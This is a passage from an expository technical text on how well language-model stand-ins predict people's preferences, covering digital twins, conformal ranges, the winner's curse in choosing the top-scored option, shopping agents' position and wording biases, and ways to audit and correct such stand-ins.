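The same reasoning applies to LILO's labels, because the Gaussian process that Kobalczyk and colleagues use treats wrong labels as independent mistakes. In a round of 64 labels, LILO could write four summaries and use each for 16 labels, which would take three extra calls. Mistakes that differ between summaries would then partly cancel out. The labels might also contradict one another more often, which would make the utilities harder to fit. Nobody has published a test of this, and the extra summaries wouldn't help if the office worker had never mentioned something important, because all four would come from the same conversation.

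Calls can share other things besides a summary, such as the wording of the prompt or the model itself. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini score the same texts ten times for *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, and compared its scores with those of two other models. On a scale from 0 to 1, repeated scores from GPT-4o mini had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05, depending on the quality it was judging. The standard deviation between the three models was 0.10 to 0.22. Ten calls to one model would have given very consistent scores that a different model might not have matched.

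Using several models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight models vote on which of two chatbot answers containing advertising people would prefer, with a tie as a third option. The majority vote was right only 48% of the time in one version of the test and 50% in the other. One small model that the researchers had trained on human preferences did better in both.

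### Ranges based on the person's own scores

A method called conformal prediction uses some scores from the person to produce a range that allows for persistent error as well as scatter. Suppose the traveller rates 19 flights from 1 to 5 and the model predicts each rating. The software sorts the 19 errors by size, from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage it takes the 18th error, because 18 is 90% of 20, one more than the number of errors. If that error is 1, the range for any new flight is every rating within 1 point of the model's prediction, so a prediction of 4 gives 3 to 5.

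The guarantee comes from ranking all the errors from smallest to largest. If the new flight is drawn in the same way as the 19 rated ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. The chance that it is among the 18 smallest is therefore 18/20, or 90%, and ties can only raise it. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, though its ranges will be wide.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, applied the method to four models that rated summaries of news articles on a five-point scale, using average human ratings as the standard. All 16 combinations of model and criterion reached the 90% target, but the ranges contained about 3.0 of the five ratings for relevance, 3.9 for coherence, and 4.9 for fluency and factual consistency. A range that includes almost every possible rating is nearly useless for judging a summary, though it does give the developer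 a reason not to rely on the model's fluency scores.

Gupta and Kumar also suggest using the width of the range to decide which individual scores to trust, but the evidence for this is weaker. With a single threshold, the width depends only on where the prediction falls on the scale. If the threshold is 1, a prediction of 3 gives three possible ratings and a prediction of 5 gives two, however hard the text was to judge. The correlation between width and error was 0.58 across all models and criteria but only between −0.01 and 0.34 within individual criteria, so most of the overall correlation reflects differences between criteria.

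The 90% is also an average over all flights, so the ranges could be right for nearly every daytime flight and wrong for half of the overnight ones. If the traveller rated 19 ordinary flights, the guarantee doesn't cover the 20 that the model scored highest out of 400, because the software chose those differently.

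## How closely the answers match those of real people

Kobalczyk and colleagues have not tested LILO on a real decision maker and leave studies with people to future work. In their main experiments, Llama 3.3 70B served as both the stand-in and the office worker, and the simulated worker had a written description of the true utility function.

This is a sensible way to test a search method, because the researchers know the right answer for every pair and can repeat each problem many times. But it can't measure how closely the stand-in's answers match a real person's. A real worker has no formula for their preferences, may work out what they want only after seeing a few options, and may later change their mind. The two copies of Llama also use words in the same way. If the simulated worker writes "a slight draught" for air moving at 0.15 metres per second, the stand-in will probably take the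 phrase to mean about 0.15, because it would describe that speed the same way. A real person might use the phrase for air moving twice as fast.

Giving the worker's part to another company's model may not solve the problem. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the sentences that 18 models and human readers picked out of texts. On the study's agreement score, a typical pair of models scored 0.093 and a pair of readers 0.040. Two models from 2024 scored 0.056, close to the human level, while two from 2026 scored 0.178. Agreement between models and readers also rose, but only to the level that two readers reach with each other. This evidence is indirect, because picking sentences is a different task from stating preferences, but a newer simulated worker may be easier for another model to understand than a real worker.

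In most studies with real people, the model receives a profile, such as a person's age and earlier survey answers, and predicts how that person will answer a question the profile doesn't cover. In LILO and LISTEN, the model instead applies wishes that the decision maker has just stated about the choice at hand. The traveller's remark about landing in the middle of the night is directly relevant to flight C, unlike her age and personality scores. A model could therefore be bad at predicting people from profiles and still be good at applying stated wishes. The profile studies are relevant where the traveller hasn't stated a wish, as with airlines, because the model then has to guess what someone like her would want.

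### Twins with 500 answers each

Early comparisons gave models little information about each individual. Goli and Singh (2024) found that models' preferences could differ materially from people's but were still useful for generating hypotheses, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have since tried to build a "digital twin" of each person, a model that uses a long record of the person's earlier answers to answer new questions as that person.

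Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested such twins in 19 preregistered studies with 164 measures in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, later published in *Science Advances*. The 1,784 participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities, economic preferences and buying decisions, which took about 145 minutes on average. GPT-4.1 received all of a person's answers, about 128,000 characters, and then answered the same new questions as that person, on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms and sharing news articles.

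The researchers used two main scores. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 83%. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had twins that gave higher answers. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each measure and then averaged the results.

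| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| All 500-odd answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Giving the model the full record raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points over giving it no information about the person. The full record's 0.2-point lead over the demographic facts was not statistically significant. It improved the correlation more, but a correlation of 0.20 is still weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

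The researchers also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the earlier survey, but ordinary GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 had the highest correlation, 0.23. A summary about a tenth as long as the full record worked roughly as well.

### How 75% accuracy can go with a weak correlation

Suppose four travellers rate how much a connection bothers them, from 1 to 7, and two stand-ins predict their ratings:

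| | Traveller 1 | Traveller 2 | Traveller 3 | Traveller 4 | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rating | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Stand-in X | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 75% | 0.20 |
| Stand-in Y | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 75% | 0.99 |
| The same answer for everyone | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 83% | none |

Both stand-ins miss by 1.5 points on average, a quarter of the six-point scale, which makes them 75% accurate. Stand-in X picks out the traveller who minds connections most but puts the other three in reverse order. Stand-in Y always guesses too high but puts all four travellers in the right order. Answering 4 for everyone is more accurate than either, although it ignores the differences between the travellers. An accuracy of 75% is therefore easy to reach on questions where most people's answers are fairly close together.

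Neither score quite measures what a flight search needs, which is to put flights in order for one traveller. A stand-in based only on what most people like would get many pairs right, because nearly everyone dislikes a 1 am landing. The correlation shows whether a stand-in can also identify when this traveller differs from most people. Identifying those differences is the main reason to give it information about her.

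### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues described five patterns in the twins' errors. They had not preregistered this part of the analysis, so it is more exploratory than the scores above.

The twins were too much alike, which the researchers call insufficient individuation. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 measures. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers differed from its own person's by 0.252 on average, but by only 0.175 from the answers GPT-4.1 gave when it knew nothing about the person. Even a perfect twin's answers would differ somewhat from its person's, because people's answers contain random variation. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* reports a similar lack of variety among simulated users based on real users' histories. Their scores for ranking individual items looked good, at 0.72 to 0.85, but their similarity to one another was 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 means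 identical, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for the matching real users.

Sampling one model repeatedly doesn't produce as much variety as asking different people. *CogGym* (2026) compared the spread of repeated answers from one model with the spread across human participants. GPT-5.2's answers had 72% of the human spread, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38% and Claude Opus's 10%. A developer who asks a model 100 times what the traveller wants shouldn't treat the answers as a sample of 100 travellers.

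The second distortion is stereotyping. The twins' answers were closer to the answers of twins given only demographic facts (a distance of 0.132) than to the real people's answers. The rest of the record must have had some influence, since adding it raised the correlation from 0.15 to 0.20.

Representation bias means that the twins predicted some groups better than others. Accuracy tended to be higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. A stand-in that performs well in an office pilot could therefore do worse with the wider public.

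The researchers also found ideological biases. The twins' answers showed more trust in others, more acceptance of hiring algorithms and less concern about targeted advertising than the answers of the people they represented. A traveller's stand-in with the same bias might predict that she is happy to share her data for a discount.

The last distortion is hyper-rationality. On questions with correct answers, the twins tended to answer correctly even when the people they modelled didn't know the answer. They also failed to reproduce the attraction and compromise effects, in which adding a third option changes how people choose between the first two. This is a fault if the twin is meant to predict what the traveller would click on, but she may not want a decoy fare to influence a twin that chooses for her.

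The twins didn't always avoid such effects. They showed a strong default effect (the tendency to stay with a preselected option) in a well-known published experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the published result from its training data. A test based on famous experiments can therefore overstate how well a model imitates people.

### The retest ceiling

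People don't always give the same answer twice, so even a perfect predictor would miss some of their answers. To judge a weak correlation fairly, we need to know how high it could have been.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measure how much of the variation between people a model's predictions explain. They subtract the average human answer to a question from both the person's answer and the model's. If people on average give a late landing 3 out of 7 and a traveller gives it 5, her deviation is +2. The squared correlation between the human deviations and the model's is the share of the variation explained.

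To see how large that share could be, write each deviation as

d = s + e

where s is the stable part and e changes from one occasion to the next. If e is unrelated to s and to the e from another occasion, the correlation between a person's deviations on two occasions is

Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(e))

A predictor that knew s exactly would have a squared correlation with d of

Cov(s, d)² / (Var(s) · Var(d)) = Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(e))

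The two results are the same, so the retest correlation is also the largest share of the variation that any predictor can explain. Ahn and colleagues call this share the test–retest ceiling. They calculated a ceiling of 61.2% from the survey on which the twins are based, in which 2,058 people answered 49 suitable questions twice, usually about four weeks apart. The person's own earlier answer would explain only about 37% of the variation (0.612 squared), because that answer also contains random variation.

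On those 49 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's predictions explained 5.3%. The next table adds the other three datasets the researchers analysed and compares the model's accuracy with that of a predictor that gives each participant the average answer of the others.

| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | Variation between people explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 twin studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
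| The original twin survey | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| US election surveys | GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| 40 social science studies | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

In all four, the average answer was more accurate than the model. The 4.4% for the twin studies corresponds to a correlation of 0.21, close to what Peng and colleagues found by a different calculation.

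An earlier version of *Item-Mean Surrogates* reported that the share explained was 3.05% for the twin studies, with a ceiling of 53.6%. As a check, the researchers randomly matched people with other participants' profiles 10,000 times, and the share explained never rose above 0.028%. So the twins contain some information about the people they represent, though not much.

Ahn and colleagues also split the variation in answers into parts. Only 6.4% comes from some people giving higher answers than others on all questions. Another 38.8% is noise, and the remaining 54.8% comes from people's stable reactions to particular questions. For example, a traveller may mind connections more than most people do but mind late landings less. The model captured about a tenth of the variation from these stable reactions, while the person's earlier answer to the same question captured 58%. The model did much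 better on ten questions about policy than on the rest, which suggests that a profile helps when it is related to the question. The researchers can't tell whether the profiles lacked the necessary information or the model failed to use it.

Predicting the average reaction is still useful. Nobody has rated the traveller's 400 flights, so her software has no human averages. A model that can estimate them will rule out many bad options, but it would pick much the same flight for anyone making the trip.

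Accurate averages can also hide a poor match between twins and individual people. Wang and colleagues point out that shuffling the twins' answers among people would leave every average and treatment effect unchanged but destroy any match between twin and person. In their reanalysis of 12 of the twin experiments, the twins could reproduce average effects but were little help in identifying who differed from the average. A small sample of human answers can correct an error in the average but can't supply information about individuals that the predictions lack.

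### Profiles that contain more of the answer

The match is closer when the profile covers topics similar to those in the questions. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants also took surveys and played economic games for money. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. A prediction counted as right only if it matched the person's answer exactly.

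| Source of the prediction | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with both | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With both sources, the model's accuracy is about two thirds of the way from that of always guessing the most common answer to the rate at which people repeat their own answers. A perfect predictor could beat that 79.5% rate, so it isn't a ceiling like the one above. If someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 89% of the time, two of their answers will agree about 80% of the time, but a predictor that knows their usual answer will be right 89% of the time.

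Park and colleagues also reversed the most worrying result of the twin studies. When the model had only demographic facts, its answers matched a generic simulation's 75% of the time and the real person's 61%. When it had interviews and surveys, its answers matched the generic simulation's 64% of the time and the person's 73%.

Part of the improvement over the twin studies may come from the newer model, but the questions were also easier to answer from the profile. Park and colleagues removed questions that also appeared in the interview. Even so, they estimate that the interviews contain explicit answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Surveys of attitudes are good at predicting other attitudes.

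In the economic games, however, interviews and surveys didn't help the model predict what people would do with real money. With them, its average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for the model with demographic facts and 0.28 for predicting the average choice every time. Participants who played again two weeks later differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21, so there was room to improve. What people said about themselves wasn't enough to predict how much they would share or trust. Similarly, a traveller who says she'll pay extra for a short journey may hesitate when she sees the price.

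Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got higher correlations using data not collected for building twins. They gave three open-weight models up to 766 answers from each of 500 people in a long-running German household survey, and tested the models on 183 other questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.59, about three times the correlation in the twin studies. For one version of Qwen 3, using the full record instead of an empty profile raised accuracy by nearly 11 percentage points.

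This apparently much better result comes from a test in which only about seven of the 183 questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. Far more were about migration, housing, employment and income. Someone's job and household reveal a lot about other facts of their life, so a model can do well on these questions without being any good at predicting what the person prefers.

The format of the record also affected accuracy. When all the data was available, every model was more accurate given raw questions and answers than given a written summary, both with and without extended reasoning. Gemma 4 without reasoning scored 77.3% with the raw questions and answers and 72.5% with the summary. In Park and colleagues' study, replacing the interviews with bullet-point summaries lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Summaries seem to lower accuracy more in some settings than in others,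 and neither study tested the kind LILO uses, which draws on feedback about the choice itself.

### When people have just said what they want

In the experiment closest to the traveller's situation, Rusak and colleagues had online workers describe the tasks they enjoy and then rank 50 tasks. The workers wrote as if advising a friend who was choosing tasks for them, and could earn a bonus if their description matched their later rankings. The tasks differed in pay, length and type of work, such as solving puzzles or giving opinions on politics.

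The rankings the model derived from the descriptions correlated strongly with the workers' own. But the workers' rankings were a poor standard because the tasks started in random order, and many people moved their favourites to the top and left most of the rest where they were. A disagreement in the middle of the list could therefore mean that the model had misread the description or that the worker hadn't bothered to sort. MBA students did the same with 31 assignments, even though their rankings would determine their projects for the semester.

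The model agreed more closely with workers who put more effort into ranking. Rusak and colleagues take this as evidence that untidy rankings make the model look worse than it is. That is plausible, but careful workers may have written clearer descriptions, which would also increase agreement.

In the follow-up, workers chose blind among at most three assigned tasks, which avoided long rankings. The results were fairly favourable to the model when competition was heavy. But the follow-up compared whole allocation mechanisms, so it doesn't show how often the model's preference between two given tasks would match a worker's. In LISTEN's tests, the person who wrote each description also ranked some of the options, but there were only four tasks.

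The evidence on stated wishes is more favourable than the evidence on profiles, but there is much less of it. The difference makes sense because a description of the tasks someone enjoys includes their reactions to the features it mentions, which Ahn and colleagues' profiles mostly lacked. For other features, the description is only a very short profile from which the stand-in must predict the person's reactions. Judging by the twin studies, it will then probably choose what most people would like.

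A developer could test this by having the traveller compare three flights from the same list, without telling her how the model picked them. The model would pick one using her description, one using another traveller's, and one using no description. She would need to judge a few dozen lists, since on many of them the three picks would be the same or nearly as good as one another. If she liked the flights picked from the other traveller's description as much as those picked from her own, the model would not be making good use of what she wrote. *PRISM-X* (2026) has a similar blind design for personalised chatbots. Its participants ranked four models by how much they liked them and by how likely each was to be personalised to them.

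## What goes wrong when the answers are treated as the person's utility

A stand-in that matches the traveller only roughly can still be useful if the software allows for its errors. If the software instead treats the scores as her own utilities and books the flight with the highest one, that flight is probably good, but its score is probably too high. The overestimate is likely to be larger when the list of flights is longer.

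### How picking the highest score picks out errors

Each flight's score is s = u + e, where u is the true utility and e is the error. Suppose u and e are independent and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their variances add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The highest of 100 independent draws from a standard bell curve averages about 2.51, so the highest of 100 scores is about 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55.

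Among flights with a given score s, the true utilities and errors have identical distributions and add up to s, so each averages s/2. The winner's true utility therefore averages about 1.77, and the other 1.77 of its score is error. The software's estimate is twice the utility the traveller gets on average, even though the errors average zero over the whole list.

When the two spreads differ, the share of the winner's score that is real is

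h² = σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + σₑ²)

where σᵤ and σₑ are the standard deviations of the true utilities and the errors. The winner's score overstates its utility by

(1 − h²) · √(σᵤ² + σₑ²) · κ

on average, where κ is the expected highest of n draws from a standard bell curve. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this result for AI systems that repeatedly test changes to themselves and keep the best one. Decision analysts call the effect the optimiser's curse.

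| Options | Winner's score | Winner's true utility | Utility of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

*Valuing Winners* (2026) separates two problems that appear in the table. With 100 options, the winner's score is 1.77 too high, which matters if the software uses it to decide how much to pay or whether to book. The traveller also loses 0.73 because the winner usually isn't the best flight. A stand-in that overrated every flight by $200 would have the first problem without the second. In an example from Landesberg, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and a judge gives them all the same top score. Picking among them at random yields 0.74 on average instead of 0.90.

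Longer lists still help in this calculation, raising the winner's true utility from 1.09 to 2.29. This result depends on the errors being independent of one another and of the utilities.

A rule that accepts a change only when it scores better can still leave the person worse off. Suppose the software keeps looking for a replacement for the traveller's ticket. Each candidate is worth $20 less to her than the ticket she has, and the stand-in's errors have a standard deviation of $20. About 16% of the candidates will look better. By the calculation in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, the stand-in overrates those by about $30 on average, so the software reports an average gain of about $10 on each swap while the traveller loses $20.

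### Shrinkage and a noise term

The usual remedy, called shrinkage, is to pull each score towards the average before using it. In the first example, h² is one half, so the software would halve the winning score of 3.55 and get 1.77, which is right on average.

If every score has the same reliability, shrinkage corrects the software's utility estimates but doesn't change which flight ranks first. It can change which ranks first when some scores are more reliable than others. Say the average utility is 40 and true utilities have a standard deviation of 20. Flight X has a score of 90, but its listing leaves out a lot, so the error has a standard deviation of 20. Flight Y has a score of 80, and its error has a standard deviation of 10. For X, h² is 0.5 and the adjusted score is 40 + 0.5 × 50 = 65. For Y, h² is 0.8 and the adjusted score is 40 + 0.8 × 40 = 72, so the software should book Y.

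*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tested a correction for the same problem in rankings of AI models. The correction reduced the inflation in the winner's score, but nearly tied models remained hard to rank.

A proxy model with a noise term does this kind of adjustment automatically. LILO's Gaussian process treats the labels as uncertain, so one surprising label doesn't move the estimated utilities very far. The mixture model of Chawla and colleagues also allows for random choices. For a single ranking, its probability of choosing X over Y is

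α/2 + (1 − α) · 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(X) − u(Y))))

where α is the share of random choices. If α is 0.2, even an enormous difference in utility gives X only a 90% chance of winning. A label that contradicts a large difference is then a one-in-ten accident, and the fitted utilities needn't change much to explain it.

### Errors that favour one kind of option

Shrinkage and noise terms both assume that errors are scattered over the options. Suppose the stand-in is exactly right about 95 of the 100 flights but overrates the other five by 3, perhaps because those five share a drawback the traveller never mentioned. The typical error is 0.67, compared with 1 in the first example. But about 98% of the time, one of the five overrated flights gets the highest score, and its true utility is about 1.2 on average. The traveller loses about 1.3 in utility, compared with 0.73 when every score was noisy.

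Multiplying all the scores by the same factor leaves the same flight ranked first. Calling the model more times doesn't help either, because the error is persistent. The software needs information about which kind of flight the stand-in overrates, and the scores don't contain it.

A model that is accurate on average can still lead to a bad choice. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a fitted model is accurate, stable and calibrated on past data, and the winning setting is checked on separate data. The true outcome peaks partway along a range of settings, but the model predicts the best outcome at the far end, where the true outcome is zero. If the peak is 90% of the way along, the model predicts 95% of the best possible outcome for the far end. The choice is bad because maximising the predicted outcome selects a setting unlike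 most of the past data.

Something similar could happen to LILO's office worker. If the stand-in learns that the worker dislikes cold floors, "warmer is better" will fit most of the climates tried so far. A search that follows this rule will keep raising the floor temperature until it reaches one the worker can't stand.

### What fills the gaps in a description

Errors that favour one kind of option are most likely where the person said nothing and the model had to supply a preference. In the first version of their paper, Kobalczyk and colleagues caution that a model may "encode preferences or priors too strongly" and steer the search towards its own knowledge of the world instead of the intended goal. They found the effect manageable across their test problems and suggest calibration or adaptive weighting as remedies. But their simulated decision makers had full written descriptions of their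 utility functions, so they could answer any question about a preference they hadn't yet stated. The same version mentions that Meta has used LILO in real online experiments with several competing metrics, but it doesn't measure how closely LILO's labels matched the staff's own judgements.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied what models favour when no person's wishes are in the prompt. They had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders and fitted an average utility and a variance to every outcome. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of groups of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When these models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire,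 they named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues estimated how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another, and some of the fitted values were disturbing. For GPT-4o, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States. They also found that larger models had more similar utilities, which they attribute to overlapping training data. If they are right, a second model is a poor check on the first, because both may fill a gap in the traveller's description in the same way.

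The questions behind these utilities required a choice between A and B, and later work casts doubt on how much the utilities mean. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) had GPT-4o compare lives in different countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and again found a hierarchy. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o consistently valued the lives equally. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that the answer depended on something else. Between 48% and 100% of their stated preferences were neutral, depending on the model.

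Chawla and colleagues also object that the fit assumes one noisy ranking, an assumption their tests rejected for nearly every model and task. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports that single utility functions predicted models' choices well, but that there was a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. These results make it hard to believe that GPT-4o would really sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person. They are less reassuring about stand-ins, because software that accepts only "A" or "B" creates the same conditions as the original experiment.

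Maximising can also turn a slight leaning into a fixed rule. Say that two flights differ only in airline, the traveller doesn't care which one she takes, and the model picks the first airline in 55% of calls. Software that makes one call per traveller will send 55% of such travellers to that airline, while software that takes a majority vote over many calls will send nearly all of them there. Travellers who don't care lose nothing, but the second airline loses almost all of these customers, and travellers who have a reason to prefer it lose out if they forgot to mention it.

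### Shopping agents

When a customer states no preferences, shopping agents built on different models can buy different products. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a main prompt that told the model the customer had no particular requirements and asked it to choose what would suit a typical person. The model then saw eight products in two rows of four. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Some brands of stapler never sold. Because the models differed in what they chose for a typical person, a developer who switches models may change what customers receive, even if everything else stays the same.

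Position had a large effect too. Allouah and colleagues shuffled the products and varied their prices, ratings and badges at random, then fitted a choice model. For eight otherwise identical products, the choice model implies that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one at the bottom right 4.5% of the time, and about five times as often if it were in the middle of the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offset a 17% price increase. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the favoured row switched from the bottom to the top.

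Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. When told to put price first, they became more sensitive to price and less influenced by an "Overall Pick" badge, but some of the position effect remained. The bias also persisted when the models received a plain text list instead of a screenshot. A traveller can therefore correct some of a model's leanings by stating a preference, but her software has to correct for position by shuffling the list and combining several answers.

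Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured such effects in money. A model chose between two matched products, one of which had an extra sentence in its description. The researchers raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time, and called the resulting premium the sentence's price-equivalent. They also swapped the products' positions and moved the sentence from one product to the other, so that neither position nor product could explain the result.

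When GPT-4o chose between headphones at equal prices, it picked the pair labelled "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time, but a premium of 1.6% was enough to cancel the effect. It picked "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" only 72% of the time at equal prices, but cancelling that effect took a premium of 22.3%. The two sentences contain the same information, so the traveller has no good reason to pay more for one of them. A claim that 10,000 customers had chosen a product was worth 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 item, although some of that may be a sensible response to evidence of quality. The effects varied a lot between models. For Llama 3.3 70B, the model in LILO's main experiments, the keep-or-return wording made no difference, but an expert's recommendation was worth 14%.

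GPT-4o chose the first product in 56% of all trials and in about 65% of those where the two products differed little. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first product about 97% of the time, so every product's share was about half when the results from both orders were combined. Buecheler and colleagues warn that a choice share of 50% may not mean indifference. Software that uses only the combined share could treat the traveller as indifferent when the model's choices depended almost entirely on the order of the options.

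Sellers make the selection of errors worse because they can search for errors that favor their products. In Allouah and colleagues' experiments, a second model rewrote one product's description to make the shopping agent more likely to choose it, without inventing features. A single rewrite raised the product's share of sales by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the agent. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but the best raised it by more than 20 points. The stand-in will increasingly choose products whose sellers have found its mistakes.

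The timing of an offer can affect a model's choice as much as its wording. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for an order. When three identical businesses appeared in search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. Position had strong effects in the shopping grid, so a developer can't assume that a bias found in one layout will appear in another. However, all the models favoured the first business to send an offer, accepting first offers 60 to 100% of the time, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes reaching 100%.

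Taking the first offer does no harm when the offers are equally good, but it harmed customers when the agents had more to choose from. With 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 65% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 44% for GPT-5, which was using minimal reasoning. This is the opposite of the earlier calculation, in which a longer list helps even a noisy chooser. Extra options help only if the agent compares them, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with more results contact more unsuitable businesses, receive poor offers early and accept them.

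### When preferences form along the way

So far we have treated the traveller's utilities as fixed, with the stand-in estimating them, but people often work out what they want while looking at the options. The traveller wrote that she would pay extra to avoid a long connection. Then she sees a cheap flight with a 20-hour stop in Lisbon, where an old friend lives, and realises she would love to take it. Her description was honest, and a stand-in that ranked this flight near the bottom would have read that description correctly.

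If the software shows her only the stand-in's top 20 out of 400, she never sees the Lisbon flight. She picks something from the list and says she is happy with it, and the software records a success. Her choices can show that the 20 are in the wrong order, but not that the list left out something she would have preferred. If the developer then tunes the stand-in to match her choices, its measured accuracy may rise while the Lisbon flight is still missing from her list.

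The home-finding system in Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026), *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, has a version of this problem. A language model interviews the user and sets limits, such as a maximum rent or travel time to work. The system then asks the user to compare homes that fall approximately within those limits. This reduces the number of questions when the limits are right. But if the model turns "not too far from work" into a limit of 30 minutes, the user may never get to choose a wonderful flat 35 minutes away. Eichelbeck and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work.

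LILO is somewhat better suited to changing preferences because it asks about outcomes as they appear and writes new labels each round. For example, an office worker who finds they like cooler air can mention it in round four. But the simulated workers had fixed utility functions, so the experiments couldn't test whether LILO would adapt to a real change of mind.

A simple safeguard is to reserve a few places for options the stand-in didn't choose. Suppose 40 of the 380 hidden flights have long stopovers that the traveller might like. Filling two places at random gives her about a 20% chance of seeing at least one of them, and filling five gives about 43%. Random choices waste some of her attention, so it would be better to pick one flight from each kind that the stand-in ranks low. If she chooses one of these over the top-ranked flights, her choice gives the software information it couldn't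 have got by showing only the top-ranked ones.

### Auditing before use

Developers can look for many of these problems before anyone relies on the stand-in. Ford and colleagues recommend repeating their self-consistency audit on the items and price changes the software will use, and choosing a model with smaller inconsistencies. They also advise checking the model's judgements against real people's where possible. The full audit took 4,500 calls per model, which a company that sells flights can afford but which is excessive for planning one traveller's holiday.

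A stand-in with a steady bias towards one airline could pass that audit. The developer can find such leanings by removing the traveller's description and asking the same questions. Answers that stay the same without it come from the model's general assumptions or from facts anyone would use, such as a lower fare. Including a neutral answer option separates weak leanings from strong ones. Buecheler and colleagues' price test then shows how much a badge or a turn of phrase could cost the traveller. The test needs a control with no extra sentence, because every cue will look powerful if the model hardly reacts to price. One of their models kept choosing some products at more than double the price.

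### Correcting the estimates with a few of the person's answers

Checking whether a model favours non-stop flights too much requires answers from the traveller, since an audit can only show that the model favours them. She could state the most she would pay for each of eight non-stop flights and eight with a connection, all drawn at random. Suppose the model's estimates are on average $30 too low for the non-stop flights and $20 too high for the others, and the errors within each group have a standard deviation of $40. Each average then has a standard error of 40/√8, or about $14. The $50 difference between these averages has a standard error of $20, so it is fairly good evidence of bias. The software should add $30 to its estimates for non-stop flights and subtract $20 from the rest.

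The correction replaces a persistent error of size b with the sampling error of an average over m answers, which has variance s²/m. It therefore helps on average when m is greater than s²/b². If s is $40, two answers are enough to improve on a bias of $30, but a bias of $10 takes more than 16, so small biases aren't worth correcting for one traveller.

The flights she values have to be a random sample of each kind. If she values only the stand-in's favourites, their scores will be too high partly because high scores are what made them favourites, and the software will wrongly apply a correction based on them to the whole list. As with the digital twins, the correction improves only the averages, so it fixes the gap between non-stop and connecting flights but not the order within each group.

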